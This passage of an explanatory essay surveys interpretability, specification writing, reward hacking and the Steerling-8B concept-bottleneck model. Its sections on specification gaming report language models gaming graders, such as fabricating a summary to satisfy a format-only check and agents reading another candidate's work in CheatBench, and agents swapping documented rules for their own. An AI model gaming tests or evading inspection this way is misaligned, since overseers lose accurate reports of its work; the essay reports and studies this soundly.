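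Goal misgeneralisation prevents engineers from programming a system through rewards. It also makes reading the system more valuable, because the two goals produce the same behaviour until somebody moves the coin. Training against what a readout shows is risky, though, because the network may learn to get round the readout. Any system that has to infer its goal from rewards faces the problem of misgeneralisation. Engineers can avoid this particular failure by writing the goal into the system as a separate component, as Mayer would like. But the system still has to learn what a coin looks like, and it may learn that from images in which every coin is next to the right-hand wall.

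### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The usual tests for how a trained network works may not give a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very simple example. A machine copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part holds a 1. If an engineer sets B to zero, the output still matches the input every time, so A looks like the whole mechanism. The same test makes B look like the whole mechanism, and choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help because the two are the same size. She can rule out both with an extra test, which starts from the intact machine and sets only the supposed mechanism to zero. The output still matches the input when A is zero, so A can't be the whole mechanism, and the same reasoning rules out B.

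Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to test every circuit in it, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to each circuit's neurons fitted the activations.

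They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps. They checked that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements altogether. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the width experiment had exactly one.

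These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues could show only a little at larger scale. More recent work finds a related problem in real, though still small, language models. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used a standard software library to look for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses to work out who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, each of which a competent analyst could defend, and turned every circuit into a simple statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers and the second most common in the late ones.

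The 73.2% disagreement partly reflects differences in circuit size, and fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit at all. When Mahale held size fixed and compared only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. I put more weight on that comparison. It means the method finds something real, but two careful analysts could still give contradictory accounts of where it is.

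Part of the trouble may be how researchers score circuits. They usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and check whether the circuit's output stays close to the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive. They compared pairs of equally large circuits, found by four automated methods, and checked which circuit in each pair matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. The standard score ranked the circuit that did worse on this check higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Their check on new prompts also replaced signals outside the circuit, so it is imperfect too, but the results show that two reasonable tests often disagree.

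*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there should be more than one interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the level of detail one chooses. A driver and a mechanic, for example, can describe the same car differently and both be correct. This doesn't explain the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and counted explanations that conflict at that level. They also consider a practical reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. That seems to me the right standard for building safe systems, provided the predictions cover new situations.

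Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, argues in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that developers should fix a model's concepts during training, because one can split its activations along infinitely many sets of directions and there is no ground truth for which set is correct. Fixing the concepts settles which directions to read, but it doesn't guarantee that the model relies on them in the way their labels suggest. Basu and colleagues tried to correct Steerling-8B's answers through these directions and failed.

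Non-identifiability means that several explanations of a network fit the evidence equally well. This prevents engineers from reading the network, and it prevents them from programming it when they edit the part named in the wrong explanation. A proof that works directly from the weights avoids the problem because it doesn't need an explanation. Any machine with redundant parts can have the same problem, whether or not it was learned. The problem is much smaller in ordinary software because programmers chose the parts and wrote down what they were for.

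### Abilities that may have no short description

Even if better tests left only one explanation, it might be too long for anyone to use. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Steerling-8B has about 133,000 concepts, including about 100,000 that it learned by itself and others that its developers named, plus a remainder that fits neither group. Someone who spent one minute on each concept would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, and would then know what the concepts were but not how the model combines them.

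If a description of a network is merely long, the difficulty is mostly labour, which software may be able to take over. Anybody can use a long telephone directory because each entry makes sense without the others. A worse possibility is that some abilities can't be divided into parts that make sense separately, and that no description much shorter than the weights would reproduce them.

A counting argument shows that some tasks have no short description. Adler and Shavit, whose result Shi and colleagues review, considered networks that answer many questions of the form "are these two concepts both present?" and must give the answers in a prescribed order. With 1,000 questions there are 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × …). A system that can be set up for any of them needs a different setting for each, which takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. A million questions take about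 18 million bits. No notation can give every order a short description, because there are more orders than short descriptions. By contrast, if few answers are "yes" at once, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it can compute in arbitrary ways.

The argument applies to whole families of tasks and doesn't show that any particular task is incompressible. Sorting words alphabetically, for instance, has a very short description. Nobody knows whether recognising a person can be compressed, and the evidence from trained networks is mixed. The network that does clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms uses a compact method, though researchers understood it only in retrospect. But image classifiers have identified elephants by skin texture and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding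 them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think deep learning succeeds partly because the world has algorithmic structure that networks can learn, but they expect the learned programs to behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

If a network recognises people by weighing ten thousand weak clues, a faithful explanation has to include most of those clues. "It detects people" is much shorter, but it is wrong when the network misses someone in a grey coat. People can't offer a better explanation either, because nobody has an exact definition of "person" in terms of pixels.

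This obstacle would remain even if engineers gave up neural networks. The counting argument applies to Python programs as well as to weights, so a learned program for an incompressible task would be just as long, as Mayer's critic suspected. Its length would make it hard to read and also hard to program, because an engineer who changes one clue among ten thousand can't easily tell what else will change. Length is less of a problem for proofs, since a computer can check a proof that no person could follow, although finding one may be computationally hard. But somebody still has to write down what to prove, and a theorem about recognising people correctly would need the very description that may not exist.

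## Writing a specification that says what is meant

Engineers can write a specification as a formula, a score, a set of examples or a page of English, and the form they choose determines who can check it. Lahiri orders the forms used for ordinary programs by how much of the behaviour they specify. A test states the right output for one input. A contract covers every input, with a precondition that must be true before the program runs and a postcondition that must be true afterwards. A program can check simple contracts as it runs, while languages such as Dafny pass contracts to a verifier, which tries to prove them for all inputs. A few specifications are complete enough for software to generate the program from them. 3DGen did this for 20 standard network formats, starting from published English descriptions.

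### An empty list is always in order

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of whole numbers, and writes the postcondition that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and a verifier will prove it correct. The programmer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as many times as before. With that condition added, each input has exactly one permitted output. If the program instead sorts deliveries by date, the same two conditions allow deliveries on the same day to come out in either order, so a programmer who wants to keep them in their original order has to add that requirement.

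Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", even though an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check found the fault by altering the known answers to tests and counting how many of the wrong answers the specification rejected. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, so this one was sound but incomplete. Requiring the result to contain an element if and only if both lists contain it fixed the fault.

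### The robot that never moves

Preconditions and postconditions suit a program that starts, finishes and returns an answer. A robot keeps running, so engineers often describe its behaviour in temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The warehouse rule becomes

□(person_in_aisle → ¬enter)

or "always, if a person is in the aisle, do not enter". A robot that never leaves its charging point obeys this perfectly. The company therefore adds □(request → ◇delivered), meaning that every request eventually leads to a delivery. The two rules now conflict if somebody stays in the aisle for good, so the company requires deliveries only on condition that the aisle keeps becoming empty, □◇empty. That opens another loophole. A robot that parks across the end of the aisle and traps a worker inside makes the condition false, and it then has no duty to deliver anything.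 Even without this trick, "eventually" allows a delivery in forty years' time. Engineers can close each of these gaps with a line or two, but only after somebody has thought of it.

The word "person" is a different kind of gap, because nobody can define it in terms of pixels. Engineers instead use thousands of example images that annotators have labelled as showing a person or not. The main strength of examples is that the annotators don't need to explain how they recognise people. But the examples don't specify what to do with images unlike them, such as one of the visitor in the grey coat.

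A reward function, unlike the temporal rule, lets the robot make up for breaking the rule by delivering more boxes. If the robot earns 1 point per box and loses 100 for entering an occupied aisle, it scores higher by entering whenever that leads to more than 100 extra deliveries. People sometimes want such a trade-off, for example between speed and motor wear, but here the company wanted a prohibition.

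### Rules in plain language

Developers of language models also write long documents in ordinary English that describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring their company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The answers of twelve models from four developers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

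Zhang and colleagues then asked three models to judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Where the five answers differed most, the judges faulted all of them in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict, and the team found contradictory principles when they read such cases. The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among all three, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer judges might do better than these models from 2025, but much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the document's wording differently.

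*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even precisely drafted rules become ambiguous when applied to new situations. Courts reduce this ambiguity by ranking some laws above others, following earlier rulings and using agreed methods of reading a statute. A developer could rank its principles in the same way, though a ranking doesn't settle whether a principle applies to a particular case.

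### High scores that nobody wanted

In specification gaming, a system scores well by doing something its designers or users did not intend, as the backward-driving Roomba did. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The score itself was wrong, unlike in goal misgeneralisation, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

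Language models do this outside games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring code checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. Every leading model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. The team also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

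*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent agents with harder temptations. In one task, an agent must write a piece so that an interviewer can assess its writing. Log files in its workspace lead to another candidate's piece. The instructions do not explicitly forbid reading it, though any human applicant would know not to. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate across ten kinds of task, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. A low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat planted in these tasks.

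Phan and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 4.2% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 16.3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. A fuller specification therefore doesn't reduce cheating in every model, and the drops are hard to interpret because an agent could also take the added sentence as a hint that somebody may be checking. A few tasks already forbid the use of code, so some of what the benchmark counts as cheating is disobedience rather than gaming. The trend may be improving. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed violations on five sets of tasks generally rose with each new release until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, when they fell.

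### What a reward leaves out

An incomplete reward can do more damage the harder a system optimises it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a recommendation service whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four amounts, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 7 units each of variety and well-being and 1 unit each of revenue and engagement, for a total of 16. An algorithm that maximises only revenue plus engagement may raise the total at first, since 5 units of each of the four gives the highest possible total, 20. But the algorithm's own score is highest at about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which gives a total of 14.1,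 less than at the start.

The loss stops there because pushing variety below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worlds in which reducing one attribute always leaves room for more of another. It assumes that people want more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up a shared resource, and that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If the score leaves out even one attribute, and that attribute can fall low enough, fully optimising the score drives true utility below any given level. This holds regardless of which attributes the designer includes or which optimisation algorithm is used.

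The paper also proves that two changes would help. The first is for the system to keep everything outside its score unchanged, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a list of what the score omits. The second is for people to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Without the assumption about waste, the policy with the best worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

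Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy, the reward that stands in for the true one, cannot be gamed. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), π and π′, such that

*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′),

where *J* is the expected total reward. Switching from π to π′ then improves the score and makes things worse. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not. Any improvement in the score means at least one more counted room, and the most it can cost is one kitchen.

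That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every time and the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true value falls to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. But with a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight ways of choosing rooms, there is always some unhackable proxy that meets neither condition.

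The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy, a definition that Skalse and colleagues admit is strict. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee against gaming, but doesn't show that gaming will happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward repaired with its method passes this test.

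A small error in a proxy reward can lead an agent to avoid the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the proxy is correct everywhere except at one step on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

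### Definitions, second opinions and questions

Harm is one of the hardest words to define precisely. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a definition that uses a causal model, a set of equations that describe how events depend on one another. Roughly, an action harms someone if she ends up worse off than some default level, and if the action, rather than an alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. A robot that runs over a worker's foot when it could have braked has harmed her. If the robot fails to bring her a first-aid kit, whether it has harmed her depends on the default, that is, on whether she could expect it to bring one.

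*Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Its own definition compares the outcome with what a default action would have led to, so it too requires somebody to choose the default. Such definitions are useful because they make that choice explicit, so people can debate it, but they don't help a robot recognise an injured foot on camera.

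Another approach is to learn the specification, for instance by training a reward model on people's judgements. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy separately. Writing several specifications of the same task can also expose gaps in its description. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a language model translate programming tasks into two formal languages. One task was to check whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another. The model's translations mostly agreed within each language, but conflicted between languages on the empty word, a case the task description had left open. Comparing translations within only one language would have missed this gap, which was for the user to settle.

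Systems can also ask users what they mean. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ and asks the user which output is right. Given a request for the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, they want each element only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. It is harder for a system to know when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to do this, and it asked for clarification on about 85.6% of vague instructions and guessed at the rest.

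Asking the user questions helps only if the user knows the answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. Its owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply was lost, so a retry would charge the customer twice, but the owner doesn't know this. Testing the specification against cases with altered answers has the same limit, because they expose a gap only if somebody knows the right answers. Comparing the formal version with the original request doesn't help either, because, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes, whatever the user failed to mention is probably missing from both.

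### Letting the model infer the intention

A capable agent could read the logs and work out that each order needs exactly one charge. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks to measure how well agents find such unstated requirements. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover from the files or by running experiments, and an instruction from a simulated user who knows at most two of them. When all five were written out, eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, they completed 3% to 28% at the first attempt, and 23% to 63% after four attempts with reports of what had gone wrong. Two models that did about equally well with full instructions, GLM-5.3-Flash (78%) and MiMo-v2.6-Pro (81%), completed 11% and 28% of the tasks at the first attempt with partial ones.

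These tasks leave out more information than most users would. Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions in 100 real coding sessions left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, and the other 48% had to come from the user.

Better models infer more of what a request leaves out. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), where agents build systems for a sponsor, withholding the constraints cut the scores of three leading models by 0.28 on average. Their scores fell only slightly further when the sponsor described only a symptom or asked for the wrong solution. GPT-5.5, a weaker model, fell from 0.51 to 0.15 without the constraints, and to about 0.05 in the other two cases. But *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated constraints, such as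 a person's privacy or accessibility needs, and the best model passed only 48.3%.

A model can also represent what someone wants and fail to act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six small open models messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some people wanted appreciation and others wanted criticism. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the two groups perfectly in all six models. Yet when people wanted only appreciation, three of the models withheld advice just 57% to 65% of the time. Steering raised this to between 85% and 98%, but at that strength it could also override an explicit request. Steering still worked much better here than it did for Basu and colleagues with medical hazards.

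Relying on inference has drawbacks even when the guesses are good. An inferred rule may change with the model or the wording of the request, whereas a written rule stays the same from one run to the next, and people other than its author can check a system against it. In a quarter of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and kept to it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that unclear instructions about servers and deployments often led agents to act on the wrong target, and that signs of how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect. DWIM's `delete *` was a guess of this kind, though DWIM printed a notice first.

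Formal verification needs a fixed statement to prove rather than a guess about what the user meant, so inferring the user's intent is most useful before that statement is written. For example, an agent that has read a shop's payment logs can propose the rule that the shop must charge each order exactly once, and show the owner the log entries that suggest it. The rule is short enough for her to approve and exact enough for a program to check. If the agent follows the rule without telling her, customers may well pay the right amount, but nobody will have a written rule to test the next version of the checkout against.

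## Networks that compute through named concepts

A written rule about people in aisles is easier to check if some number inside the robot's network represents "person". Engineers can name this concept before training and make the network compute its answer from it, rather than search for the number afterward. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this design, called the concept bottleneck model, in 2020.

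One part of such a network turns the input into a value for each named concept, and another part computes the answer from those values alone. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, and reduces two losses. The concept loss measures how far the values are from the concept labels, and the prediction loss measures how far the answer is from the right one. In the original design, the answer was a weighted sum of the concept values.

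Suppose the warehouse robot computes a stopping score of 4 × "person" + 2 × "obstacle", and stops if the score is above 3. For the visitor in the grey coat, it computes 0.2 for "person" and 0.5 for "obstacle", so the score is 1.8 and it drives on. An engineer who looks at these values can see which one is wrong. If she sets "person" to 1, the score becomes 5 and the robot stops. This corrects the one decision without retraining, but the network will still miss the next person in a grey coat.

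### Values that mean more than their names

The correction is reliable only if the "person" value represents nothing but whether a person is present. Suppose wet floors lengthen the robot's stopping distance, but nobody included "wet floor" among the concepts. The network can still lower its prediction loss by passing that information through "person". It could give "person" a value of 0.90 on a dry floor and 0.99 on a wet one, so that a higher value makes the robot brake sooner. Both values are close to the correct label of 1, so the concept loss stays small. But when the engineer sets the value to 1 by hand, the robot also brakes as if the floor were wet.

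Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a value named "sports" that also carries information about gender. To prevent leakage, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately and gave the second part the true labels, so it never learned to use anything hidden in the predicted values. Another idea is to round every value to 0 or 1, but a network could still encode hidden information in concepts that don't matter to the answer. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites four papers with "leakage" in their titles, one of them about bottlenecks with rounded values.

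The wet floor affects braking whether or not anyone named it, so preventing leakage still leaves the network without information it needs. Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because text can be about anything. Later designs therefore added a channel for unnamed concepts. This channel can carry the missing information, but it means that part of the computation no longer uses named concepts.

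### Labelling the training text

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that Basu and colleagues tested on medical hazards, applies this approach to language. Its developers needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for people to label, so they built a system called Atlas to produce them.

Atlas split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged each passage by topic, purpose, tone and other attributes, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, and Atlas discarded about 17,000 whose tags had too little in common. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, of which about 38% concern science and 8% medicine. Atlas then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it on 11 billion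 passages.

The resulting labels are fairly loose. Mistral rated how well they fitted a sample of passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94. People who checked a small sample of labels from earlier stages scored them about 0.4 higher than Mistral did.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that were unusually common in the passages with that label. Nine people tried to name the concept from the words alone. They recognised a concept in 55% of attempts and called the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how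 the team had picked them, so the raters were distinguishing between plausible names.

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a list of words about as well as a person can. But the words came from the training text, so the study can't show whether "tenant-landlord law" means the same thing inside Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues also tested this more directly by looking up which tokens each concept makes more likely in the model and having Mistral rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept.

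### How the concepts add up to a score

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the standard type of network for language models. At each position in the text, it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary model would multiply *h* by a final set of weights to give every possible next token a score. Steerling-8B first replaces *h* with a sum of three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

Here each concept *i* has a value *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which changes with the text, and a fixed direction *K*ᵢ, which the model learns in training. *k̂* is the sum of *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ over the known concepts, which are those in the Atlas library. *û* is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h* after subtracting *k̂* and *û*.

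The final step is linear, so the score of a token *y* also splits into three parts:

score(*y*) = *k̂*·*W*ᵧ + *û*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ

where *W*ᵧ is the list of final weights for that token. A single known concept contributes *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ·*W*ᵧ). For example, if "tenant-landlord law" has the value 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the weights for "deposit", it adds 1.8 to the score of "deposit". Setting the concept to zero while leaving everything else alone lowers that score by exactly 1.8. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position, so a person can read the whole list.

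### Training the concepts

The model uses masked diffusion. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, often filling in later words before earlier ones. Training also uses three other losses to shape the concepts.

The labels record only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the concept loss combines the values at the hidden tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept, 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The loss compares this probability with the label. It treats a concept without a label as absent, even if Atlas overlooked it, so the model also learns from Atlas's omissions.

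The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply the part of *h* that the labelled concepts don't account for, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlations between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't store the same information. Training also blanks out some of the residual at random, so that the model relies on it less.

To limit leakage, the team adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy. Early in training, the model always used the true labels in place of its own concept values. Later it used them half the time, and by the end it never used them, because a model in use has no labels. In that final stage, only the concept loss kept the values matched to the concepts they were named for. None of the four measures that Madsen and colleagues track is a direct test for leakage.

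One of the four is the concept loss, which reached 0.002. Assigning every concept the same small probability would give a similar loss, about 0.0023, because each passage has few labels (about eight out of 33,732 in a test of the labelling model). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more informative figure, an AUROC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

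Steerling-8B can also estimate which words in a prompt affected its answer. A natural test is to remove a word and see what changes, but an ordinary model may never have been trained on text with gaps. Steerling-8B has, because its training hides tokens behind a special mask. The method moves a word's numerical representation in small steps from the mask to the real word and adds up the effect on the score. Training covers only the two ends of this path, not the blends between them, although Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the whole path.

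To trace an answer to the training data, the system searches its 11 billion stored passages for ones similar to the answer. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes this as finding the documents that shaped an output, but the technical paper says that the search measures similarity and doesn't estimate what the model would have written without a given document. The difference shows in one of the company's own examples, where the model wrote a story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville. The search returned a blurb for a children's detective book and a description of an old farmer's animals, neither of which is a convincing source for Mathville.

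### Steering by concept

An engineer can steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to its activations as it generates text. Researchers steer ordinary models in much the same way, but they first have to estimate the direction, which Steerling-8B already has in its weights. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gave the model the prompt "Things to know before you start". Without steering, the model continued with advice on installing computer games. Nguyen then steered the continuation towards five other subjects. Across 100 concepts, a judge model rated the quality of steered text about 16% below that of unsteered text.

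Removing a concept is harder. When the team subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely because they pointed in the opposite direction to the concept. The team fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept would have raised.

Steering didn't work well at first. Near the end of the main training run, Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering scored 1.07 for concept expression and 0.97 for quality, while prompting scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. The team concluded that the model's training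 had never included injected directions and that the model had no way to respond to them.

It therefore added four short training phases on text with labels on individual tokens. These phases injected a concept's direction at the labelled tokens and rewarded the model for raising the concept's value and for favouring words associated with it. The finished model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, with a harmonic mean of 1.15, almost the same as prompting had achieved on the earlier version. A built-in direction may still be useful where someone could override an instruction in the prompt. But the model's concepts gave reliable control only after this separate training, even though the exact sum had been there from the start.

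Guide Labs tested safety with prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. It suppressed harmful concepts and copied the pattern of concept values behind the reply "I cannot help with that" onto harmful prompts. Together, these changes reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%, slightly lower than for a similar-sized Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Harmful prompts have to be identified first, because imposing the refusal pattern on every request would make the model refuse harmless ones too.

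### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concepts reduce capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: language models that write from left to right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They found that the module made a small, fixed change to the rate at which models improve with more computation, and that the loss of capability didn't grow with scale.

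They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but the direct comparisons cover much less. Training used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for models without concepts and 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ for models with them. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these amounts, and the team compared it with other developers' models instead of a matching model without concepts.

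Within the range tested, models with concepts improved slightly faster as compute grew than models without them. Madsen and colleagues warn that this is partly an artifact of using the same size concept library in every model. The concept module takes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so small models with concepts start at an unusual disadvantage. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is reasonably close for such a large extrapolation.

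Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, average between 48.2% and 67.3%, and Steerling-8B is about 11% below their mean of 57.8%. After training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on a somewhat different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the mean of five such models. Some of the gap is unrelated to concepts, because the main training run hid too many tokens in its later stages and included too little mathematics and code, which the team only partly made up for afterwards. Without an otherwise identical model that lacks the concepts, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from them.

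Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that models become easier to understand as they grow. It reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping the known and discovered parts separate, while more training data made the concepts match their names better. The company says that Steerling-8B separated the two parts better than predicted, with an overlap of 1.55 against a forecast of 2.16. That forecast used total compute alone. A more detailed formula, which fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62, less than half the actual overlap. The overlap rose to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. Scale seems to help with readability, but later training can undo some of the gain.

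### Causes or labels

In *Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic argued that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. AI safety researchers call training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it "the most forbidden technique".

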